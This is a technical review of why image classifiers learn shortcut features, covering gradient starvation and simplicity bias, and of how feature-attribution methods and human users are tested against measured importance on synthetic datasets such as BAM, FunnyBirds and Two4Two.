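The gradient from a training image shrinks as the network becomes confident of the correct answer. If that confidence comes from one feature, little gradient may remain for learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this gradient starvation. In the case it analyzed, the most frequent features in a class slowed the learning of the rarest. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features of unequal strength.

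A model with two inputs shows how the gradient shrinks. Suppose colour is +3 for class A and −3 for class B, shape is +1 for A and −1 for B, and the logit is w_c × colour + w_s × shape. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.4. On an image of class A, each step adds 0.4 × push × input to each input's weight, where the push is 1 minus the predicted probability of A. Images of class B produce the same changes by symmetry. The last column gives the shape weight in a second model, trained on images whose colours are unrelated to the class.

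| Step | Push | Colour weight after the step | Shape weight after the step | Logit for class A | Shape weight if colour is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.743 | 0.248 | 2.48 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.279 | 2.79 | 0.543 |

The first step raises the probability of the correct class to 88%, mostly through colour, and the push falls from 0.50 to 0.12. After three steps, the shape weight is about half as large as it would be without the colour cue. The weight would take about 55 steps to reach 0.543, which the second model reaches in three.

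Because this model is linear, the two weights keep a ratio of 3 to 1 from the first step onwards. Switching the colour always changes the logit nine times as much as switching the shape. The preference for colour therefore comes from the difference in scale. Starvation slows the growth of the shape weight but never stops it, because a larger logit always lowers the cross-entropy loss.

A nonlinear network may first have to form a shape detector in its hidden layers. If the gradient shrinks before the detector has formed, the network might never use shape. A model without hidden layers cannot show this, but an experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues comes closer. They trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were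 shifted slightly to leave a narrow straight gap between them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay, the Adam optimizer and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

### What the starvation theorem covers

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs in a very wide network with two classes and two weakly coupled features. They take the matrix of slopes for all training examples, multiply each row by the example's label, and split the result into independent patterns. Each pattern is a feature, and its size is the feature's strength, s. With cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on large weights, the network's final response z₂ to the weaker feature satisfies

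dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening the stronger feature reduces the response to the weaker one.

A feature in this sense is not necessarily a generative factor. In the worked example, colour and shape always agree, so they form a single feature and the theorem for two features does not apply. Hermann and colleagues object that strength also mixes predictivity with availability, which they were trying to separate.

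The proof led Pezeshki and colleagues to a remedy that partly tests the explanation. They penalised large logits instead of large weights, so the penalty grows when a network lowers its loss simply by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses. They tried this on red and green handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, while a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

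The researchers also removed the digits and left only the colours. The ordinary and penalised networks both then scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. But the penalised network was less confident on these images, and its high accuracy on coloured digits suggests that it had also learned the shapes. These tests are informative because each removes one cue. However, the penalty may have worked for reasons other than the proposed one, and the researchers tuned it using the test environment.

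The penalty would not have changed the 3 to 1 ratio in the worked example, because its gradient is also proportional to each input. It can favour the digits over the colours only if something in the training data distinguishes the two, such as the images in which colour gives the wrong answer.

Gradient starvation caused by cross-entropy cannot fully explain shortcut bias, because Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in networks trained with squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared error avoids starvation. In a looser sense, though, starvation also occurs under squared error, since that gradient also vanishes once the outputs match the labels.

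### Simple rules at random weights

The simplicity account begins before training. If someone fills a network with random weights, it already computes some rule, and some rules turn up far more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a general upper bound on the probability P(f) of drawing a particular rule f:

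P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the rule. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the maximum probability. The bound requires that the procedure for turning weights into rules is simple to describe, and that many settings of the weights give the same rule. The argument shows what form a network's bias must take if it has one but, as Valle Pérez and colleagues note, does not prove that the network is biased.

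One test of the bias toward simple rules used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single yes-or-no output. This gives 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If all rules were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different ones. Instead, some rules appeared very often, and all the common ones had low complexity. The frequencies fitted a curve in which the r-th most common rule has a probability of 1/(88.7r), or about 1.1% for the most common rule.

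The result barely depended on how the random weights were drawn. In a more realistic test, a four-layer convolutional network with randomly drawn weights labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Simpler labellings were again more probable, though this test used a different measure of complexity.

Networks may not always favour the simplest rule. According to Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Teney and colleagues later found that networks with random weights favour rules of a particular complexity, which depends on the activation function. If so, the architecture sets the preferred complexity before training begins.

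### From random weights to trained ones

Almost no network with random weights classifies a large training set correctly, so the bound does not directly describe trained networks. Training could reach a rare rule as easily as a common one, or favour some of the simple rules over others. Valle Pérez and colleagues bridge the gap with an informal assumption, that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples the weight settings with no training error close to uniformly. The probability that training produces a rule f that fits the data would then be

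P(f | fits the data) = P(f) / P(all rules that fit the data).

Suppose only two rules fit the training data, a colour rule with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ at random weights and a shape rule with a probability of 2⁻²⁰. If training finds rules in proportion to these probabilities, it is 1,024 times as likely to end with the colour rule. The seed would still decide the outcome, but only about one seed in a thousand would lead to the shape rule. That would fit the dSprites experiment, in which all ten initialisations led to colour and colour had the largest region of weights.

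Other results are harder to reconcile with the assumption of uniform sampling. Networks trained with SGD and Adam reach different accuracies on the Dominoes images of digits and vehicles. If this is because they rely on the digit to different degrees, the two optimisers cannot both be sampling uniformly from the same solutions. Lai and Jin describe experiments in which networks trained without gradients reached test accuracies similar to those of networks trained with SGD. This suggests that good generalisation does not require SGD, but not that the networks rely on the same cues.

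The account also concerns predicted classes rather than logits. The networks 4c and 3c + s therefore count as the same rule, although only 3c + s uses shape. The bound cannot predict how strongly a network relies on a cue that never affects its predicted class.

### Datasets with a simple and a complex feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied trained networks directly and defined simplicity in a way that doesn't require estimating Kolmogorov complexity. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if class A has positive values and class B has negative ones, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands.

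One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has 50 coordinates, any of which is enough to separate the classes perfectly. The first needs one cut to do so, and the other 49 need four each. To measure reliance, they redrew some of the coordinates at random, without regard to the class. The network's performance fell to chance when they redrew the simple coordinate, but it stayed perfect when they redrew all 49 complex ones together, and the distribution of logits barely changed. Redundancy could explain the lack of effect in the example of horns and grass, but it cannot here, because redrawing the complex coordinates together removes every substitute among them.

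The same thing happened with images built like those of Dominoes, in which the digit always matched the vehicle. The networks ignored the vehicle across several architectures and optimisers. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed, because individual logits can move up and down without changing their overall distribution.

Shah and colleagues also made the simple coordinate less reliable, so the best classifier using it alone would be right 95% of the time. The complex coordinates still allowed perfect accuracy, but the networks kept relying only on the simple one. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

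They prove that the bias exists for a smaller dataset and networks with one hidden layer. In this dataset, the simple coordinate is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The complex coordinate is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and all remaining coordinates are noise. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the complex coordinate averages zero in both classes, so in a linear model that starts with zero weights, the initial gradient for that coordinate's weight is zero. A ReLU unit can respond to the value +1 alone, but that value occurs in only a quarter of the examples. A similar unit for the simple coordinate responds to a whole class, which is half of the examples, so its initial gradient is twice as large. This early advantage could be enough to start starvation, in which case the two accounts would describe successive stages of the same process.

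Constructed datasets like these avoid the difficulty of defining a feature in a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that earlier researchers used such datasets because there was no general definition, and they give a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The accounts differ in how much they attribute to the architecture, the optimiser and the initial weights.

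| Account | Architecture | Optimiser and loss | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | Main cause, through the activation function | Minor, if training reaches the regression fit | Minor in very wide networks |
| Gradient starvation | Affects the strength of each feature | Main cause, through the cross-entropy gradient | Minor, because the simplified model has a single optimum |
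| Complexity at random weights | Main cause, through the share of weights that give each rule | Minor, if training samples solutions uniformly | Select the rule in each run, with simple rules more likely |

To test for starvation, a researcher could train networks on two sets of rendered images. Shape would be equally predictive in both, but colour would predict the class in only one. Testing the networks on the same image pairs would then show whether informative colour reduces the effect of shape on the logit. The suitable measure is half the mean squared logit change, because the total-effect index for shape would fall whenever colour added to the logit's variance. In the worked example, this measure for shape after three steps is 0.08 when colour is informative and 0.29 when it is not. Repeating the experiment with squared error would show whether the reduction depends on cross-entropy.

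The kernel account predicts instead that enlarging a cue increases the bias towards it in ReLU networks, even under squared error. It also predicts that wider networks agree more closely across seeds, because the kernel depends less on the initial weights as width increases. If very wide networks still disagreed across seeds, the fixed-kernel approximation would be a poor description of how they learn.

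The complexity account assumes that SGD and Adam sample solutions uniformly, which can be tested on a very small training set. A researcher would draw random weights repeatedly, keep the networks that classify every training image correctly, and use image pairs to measure which features they rely on. If the assumption holds, networks trained with SGD or Adam should rely on colour about as often as the randomly drawn ones do. A consistent difference would mean that the optimiser itself affects which features networks rely on. If a random network's labels were independent coin flips, about one draw in 1,000 would classify ten images correctly, but only about one in a million would classify twenty, so the test is practical only for training sets far smaller than usual.

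## Testing explanations and their users against measured importance

Most classifiers come without a generator for their images, so people often study what a network relies on with explanation methods, which need only the network and ordinary images. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores each pixel's contribution to a prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heat map. Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and a map that looks sensible can still be wrong. Researchers can check an explanation method against measured importance. They take a network whose images come from a generator, measure its reliance with image pairs, run the explanation method on the same network and compare the results.

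### Two meanings of ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the trained network's output. These can differ if the network has learned a shortcut, such as recognising cows only by the grass they stand on. A heat map that highlights the cow would then show what determines the label but not what influences the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the second meaning, which is also what image pairs measure.

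### Answer keys from designed data

The BAM benchmark tests explanation methods against an expected result that follows from how its images and labels were constructed. For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination, so the object does not help predict the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good explanation method should give the object's pixels higher scores in the first network than in the second.

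They also checked that the two networks differ. On scenes without any pasted object, the object network's accuracy was 9.7%, about chance for ten classes. The scene network scored 95.5%, slightly above its 94.0% with the objects present.

Testing whether an explanation method correctly ranks several networks by their reliance on a feature is less reliable. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes in images with pasted dogs. The dogs appeared in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter less as it became more common, and tested this by removing it from pictures of bamboo forests. When dogs appeared in one to six classes, removing them lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, in no clear order. When they appeared in seven or more, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. These results support a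 difference in importance between rare and common dogs, but not a steady decline. An explanation method that doesn't rank the first six networks in the expected order may therefore not be wrong.

Yang and Kim tested six attribution methods and one concept-based method. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features, and the ranking of the methods depended on the metric.

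CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras and colleagues published in 2022, uses networks that answer questions about synthetic scenes. Schuessler and colleagues describe it as testing whether an explanation highlights the correct object. This assumes that a network that answers correctly relied on that object.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the network instead. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it as a set of drawn birds in 50 classes, each defined by a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. The importance of part j in image x is

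g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the network's output. This is an image pair in which the second image lacks one part. Some training images also lack parts, so the altered birds are not unfamiliar to the network.

Measured importance can still be misleading when features are redundant, as with the horns and the grass. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird's class, both may get low importance values, and a heat map that correctly highlighted both would score badly.

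Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. Their time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. The key is still valid because it describes what the network does, not what it should do.

Their test on tabular data shows that the size of the change also matters here. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of three transformed inputs exceeds 0.6, and the researchers lower one input at a time by 0.01, which moves the sum by less than 0.008. If the network is confident, its probability barely changes unless the sum is already near 0.6, so the measured importance can be close to zero for all three inputs. Measuring the change in logits instead would reduce this problem.

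### Setting the weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to answer keys based on the design of the data, because a network trained on designed data need not use the designed features. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a disc in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when only the edge objects remained, but it got only one right when only the central objects remained. They conclude that the network completely ignored the centre.

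That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy can stay the same when the logit changes. For example, the logit might be +1 for the central rectangle alone and +3 for the central disc. The experiment still supports the main objection, because both central objects were part of the design but did not determine the network's predictions.

The researchers' remedy is to set the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common of several known colours in an image. To recognise a whole number N in a colour channel, it combines units that compute

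I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting I_{>N}(x) from I_{>N−1}(x) gives 1 only when x equals N. A further unit adds the results for red, green and blue, subtracts 2, and is active only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count for each colour is its logit. Every pixel in one of the known colours therefore matters, and matters equally.

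Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, passed or failed the test on this network depending on the baseline image it compared the input image with. The method multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average slope of the output along the path between the two images. With a baseline in the true background colour, a very dark grey, background pixels score zero because they match the baseline. The method failed with the usual black baseline, from which background pixels differ slightly. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

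Zhang and colleagues also used the network to evaluate the insertion test, a common way to judge heat maps when the true importance is unknown. The test adds pixels in order of their scores and records how the output changes. Its ranking of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. The correlation fell to 0.02 when the researchers made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might.

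A hand-built network provides the correct importance of every pixel, without sampling error. But trained networks seldom count pixels of exact colours as this one does, so an explanation method that works on it may fail on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a method's failure on the hand-built network as informative but a pass as inconclusive.

Measuring what a trained network relies on is another way to answer the same objection, because it does not assume that the network learned the designed features. Zhang and colleagues list Schuessler and colleagues among those who make that assumption, and the 2021 study of Two4Two did take its correct answers from the design of the dataset. Later work by Sixt and colleagues measured the network's reliance on each factor. The resulting correct answers apply to an ordinary trained network, but they depend on the measure and on how far the factors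 are changed. They also describe factors rather than pixels. A heat map cannot be compared directly with separate values for colour and roundness, because both belong to the same pixels.

### When a useful feature has no association with the class

A group that includes Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and Benedict Clark defines ground truth differently. In 2022, members of the group proposed that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Their main argument concerns suppressors, features that are unrelated to the label but help a classifier remove noise from other features.

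Suppose an object is bright (o = +1) in class A and dark (o = −1) in class B, and a lamp of random strength n, either +1 or −1, lights the whole scene. The object's pixels have the value x₁ = o + n, and the wall behind it has the value x₂ = n. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 75% of the time, because x₁ = 0 in half of the images and those could belong to either class. A classifier with the logit 2(x₁ − x₂) is always right, because subtracting x₂ removes the lamp's effect. The best classifier therefore has to use the wall, even though the wall's brightness is unrelated to the class.

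An attribution method may score the wall as highly as the object. Haufe's group regards this as an error, because someone who sees the wall highlighted will probably conclude that it differs between the classes. In medicine, the same mistake might lead someone to look for signs of disease in healthy tissue. But repainting the wall from dark to bright without changing the lamp would lower the logit by 4, enough to reverse the prediction for every object in class A. Someone shown a score of zero for the wall would not learn about this effect.

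With a generator, an experimenter can show that both observations are correct. Changing the lamp moves x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the logit the same, so the network does not rely on the lamp. Changing the wall's paint moves only x₂, which changes the logit, so the network does rely on the paint. Association is the better definition for a scientist who wants to learn about the classes, and reliance is better for predicting what the network will do when the scene changes.

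Haufe's group calls association only a necessary condition for importance. Association does not show that the network uses a feature, so their criterion must be combined with a measurement of the network.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether popular attribution methods detect what a network has learned. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on no photographs in a third.

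The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same bias but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced set had an AUROC of 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

The scores from five attribution methods barely reflected this difference. On images with a watermark, the methods gave the marked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score. When the biased and balanced sets were compared, whether the watermark had indicated the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark.

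Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to striking features of the image. Further evidence came from reversing the colour code so that low numbers stood for bright pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about as well, but some of the methods now assigned the watermarked area less importance instead of more.

The experiment counts against these methods under either meaning of ground truth, because the watermark's association with the class and its effect on accuracy both differed between the first two sets. The scores from networks trained without watermarks are harder to interpret. These networks had an AUROC of 0.90 on unmarked images, 0.87 when both classes had watermarks equally often, and 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark evidently affected their output, so some of the importance assigned to that area may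 be correct. Clark and colleagues had marked and unmarked versions of every test image, and subtracting the logits of each pair would show how much of that importance is correct.

### Lesions in known places

For a more recent benchmark on brain scans, the same group trained two generators that add a lesion to a healthy scan inside a box the user chooses (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, 2026, *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*). Every pixel outside the box stays the same, so the location of the difference between the healthy and altered scans is known exactly.

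The realism of the lesions is less certain. The generators learned from scans in which earlier researchers had inserted lesions made of smoothed noise, not from scans of patients. On a standard measure of image similarity, Wilming and colleagues report a distance of 41.69 between one generator's scans and the lesioned scans, close to the 41.75 between healthy and lesioned scans. By this measure, the generated scans resemble the lesioned ones no better than healthy scans do. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the measure covers the whole image, most of which the generator leaves unchanged.

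They present the data as a test of whether explanations highlight informative regions, but they did not test any explanation method. The scans could also provide ground truth in the other sense, because the difference between a network's logits for a healthy scan and for its altered version would show how strongly the network responds to the lesion. This difference would not show that the network uses only the box, since it could also use the surrounding tissue to detect whether the lesion is unusually bright, as with the wall and the lamp.

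### What people learned from three displays

An explanation can be accurate and still mislead its readers, so Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes of the Two4Two animals were relevant to the network. Participants watched tutorial videos, studied one kind of display, and marked each attribute as "relevant" or "irrelevant": leg position, colour, block shape, background, and posture (rotation and bending).

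The simplest display was a grid of 50 images in five columns, arranged by the network's logit from very certain it was Peeky to very certain it was Stretchy. In an earlier study of 30 people by Schuessler and colleagues, only 43% noticed a colour bias using a similar grid of 150 images. Sixt and colleagues recruited 50 people for their first study and kept 43 after exclusions. Of these, 86% correctly identified the legs as relevant, but only 49% identified colour as relevant, so a better explanation could still improve people's answers.

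The second study assigned 80 people to each of three displays. One group saw the grid. Another saw counterfactual images, which show how an animal would have to change for the network to give it a different logit. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from a middle layer of the network, illustrated with example images and highlighted regions. After exclusions, 192 people remained. The table gives the share of correct answers.

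| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactual images (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

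The overall difference between counterfactual images and the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). The counterfactual images helped people recognise that the legs and the colour were important, but they also led more people to call the background relevant. These three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned the comparisons in advance.

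Exclusions may have affected the comparison. After participants had seen their displays, Sixt and colleagues removed those whose written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding or were copied from one attribute to the next. They removed 9 of the 80 people in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If the counterfactual images confused some people so badly that they were excluded, the results from the remaining 62 overstate how well that display worked.

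Participants who saw the concept display did worse than guessing. Of these, 81% called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, but only 32% called colour relevant. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the display often highlighted the whole animal. The concepts were also only weakly related to the network's output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34. This is strong evidence against this display, but it doesn't show that every explanation based on concepts would fail.

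Written answers help explain why people missed the colour bias. Some reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals appeared in both colours. Most people who, like them, expected a rule that held for every image failed to find the bias. Others accepted that Peekies were only more likely to be blue.

### Why shape counted as relevant and posture did not

The correct answers depend on how reliance is measured. By flip rate and median logit change, the network relied on the bend of the spine about as much as on block shape, and only the R² of changes clearly separated the two. The answer key therefore counts an attribute as relevant if changing it moves the logit in a consistent direction.

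That is a reasonable definition, but participants were asked only how relevant each attribute was "for the system". Someone who thought posture mattered because turning an animal sometimes changes the prediction would have been wrong according to the answer key, even though they were right about the network.

The case for posture is even stronger because the question combined yaw, pitch, bending and roll. If their effects on the logit were independent, added up and followed normal distributions, redrawing all four together would give a median logit change of

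√(0.669² + 0.627² + 0.605² + 0.413²) ≈ 1.17,

which is more than the 0.886 for colour. By the size of its effect, posture might then rank second after the legs.

Counting posture as relevant in the answer key would lower the average scores to 72.7% for the grid, 76.1% for the counterfactual images and 39.3% for the concepts, but the order of the displays would stay the same. The gap between the first two would hardly change, because those groups gave almost the same answers about posture.

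### How far the counterfactual images moved each attribute

Sixt and colleagues made the counterfactual images with the network itself, which is invertible. They added a multiple α of the classifier's weights w to an image's features, which raises the logit by α|w|², and then ran the network backwards to get a new image. A series of such images shows how an animal gradually changes as the network's output moves towards Peeky or Stretchy.

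To measure how much each attribute changed within a series, they trained a second network, the observer, to estimate the attributes' values from unbiased Two4Two images. For every series, they subtracted each attribute's smallest estimate from its largest. The average difference was 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for block shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for background, all on scales that run from about 0 to 1.

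The small change in background seems to have misled some participants. In their written answers, 21 people said they had noticed it, and 12 of them took it to mean that the background was relevant. Part of the measured change may come from the observer network, whose typical error for background was about 0.011. If its errors were independent, they would produce an apparent change of about 0.03 in a series of ten images with a constant background. But the participants' comments suggest that some of the change was real.

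Shape changed more than colour in the counterfactual images, although redrawing one factor at a time showed that colour had the larger effect on the logit. The counterfactual images show how much an attribute changes when the logit changes, while the pairs of original and redrawn images show how much the logit changes when an attribute changes.

The correlation between block shape and leg position in the training data, where shape mostly follows position, could explain the difference. Suppose leg position L, shape S and colour C each have mean 0 and variance 1, and S = 0.8L + 0.6e, where e is the part of shape unrelated to leg position. An invertible network could store the features (L, e, C) and compute the logit L + 0.3C, which uses colour but not shape.

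Its weights are (1, 0, 0.3). Adding them to the features raises L by 1 and C by 0.3 and leaves e unchanged. When the network turns the features back into an image, it computes the shape from L and e, so S rises by 0.8. The counterfactual image changes shape more than colour, even though changing the shape alone would not affect the logit.

More generally, suppose the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and an attribute is a linear function of them. The attribute's change in the counterfactual image is then proportional to its covariance with the logit across the data. Training pushed the real network's features towards such a distribution, but not necessarily at the layer the classifier uses. Correlation is therefore a plausible explanation, but Sixt and colleagues did not test it. The attributes' scales may also contribute, since a change of 0.1 in shape is not equivalent to a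 change of 0.1 in colour.

A researcher could use the renderer to test directly why shape changes in a counterfactual image. They could read the image's attribute values with the observer network, render an animal with those values, and then return only the shape to its original setting. If the logit hardly changed, the change in shape would mostly reflect its correlation with the legs. A second test would be to train the same kind of network on data in which shape is independent of the legs. If that correlation is the cause, the change in shape should then largely disappear.

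### A key that separates association from reliance

The same correlation affects the grid. Even if the network ignored shape, round animals would still appear more often in the Stretchy columns because they tend to have Stretchy legs. The 93% of people in the grid group who called shape relevant may have noticed a pattern in the data rather than anything about the network.

The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because the three attributes marked relevant in the answer key are also the three associated with the class. A participant who knew how the dataset was made but nothing about the network could have answered all five questions correctly.

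A harder test would use an attribute that is associated with the class in the displayed images but has no effect on the network. To approximate this, researchers could train a network on images with random block shapes, confirm with image pairs that shape has little effect on the logit, and then explain the network's predictions using images from the biased dataset. The correct answer for shape would be "irrelevant", but the grid would still show round animals among the Stretchies. Another group could see rendered image pairs with their logits, to test whether people judge reliance correctly when only one attribute changes at a time.
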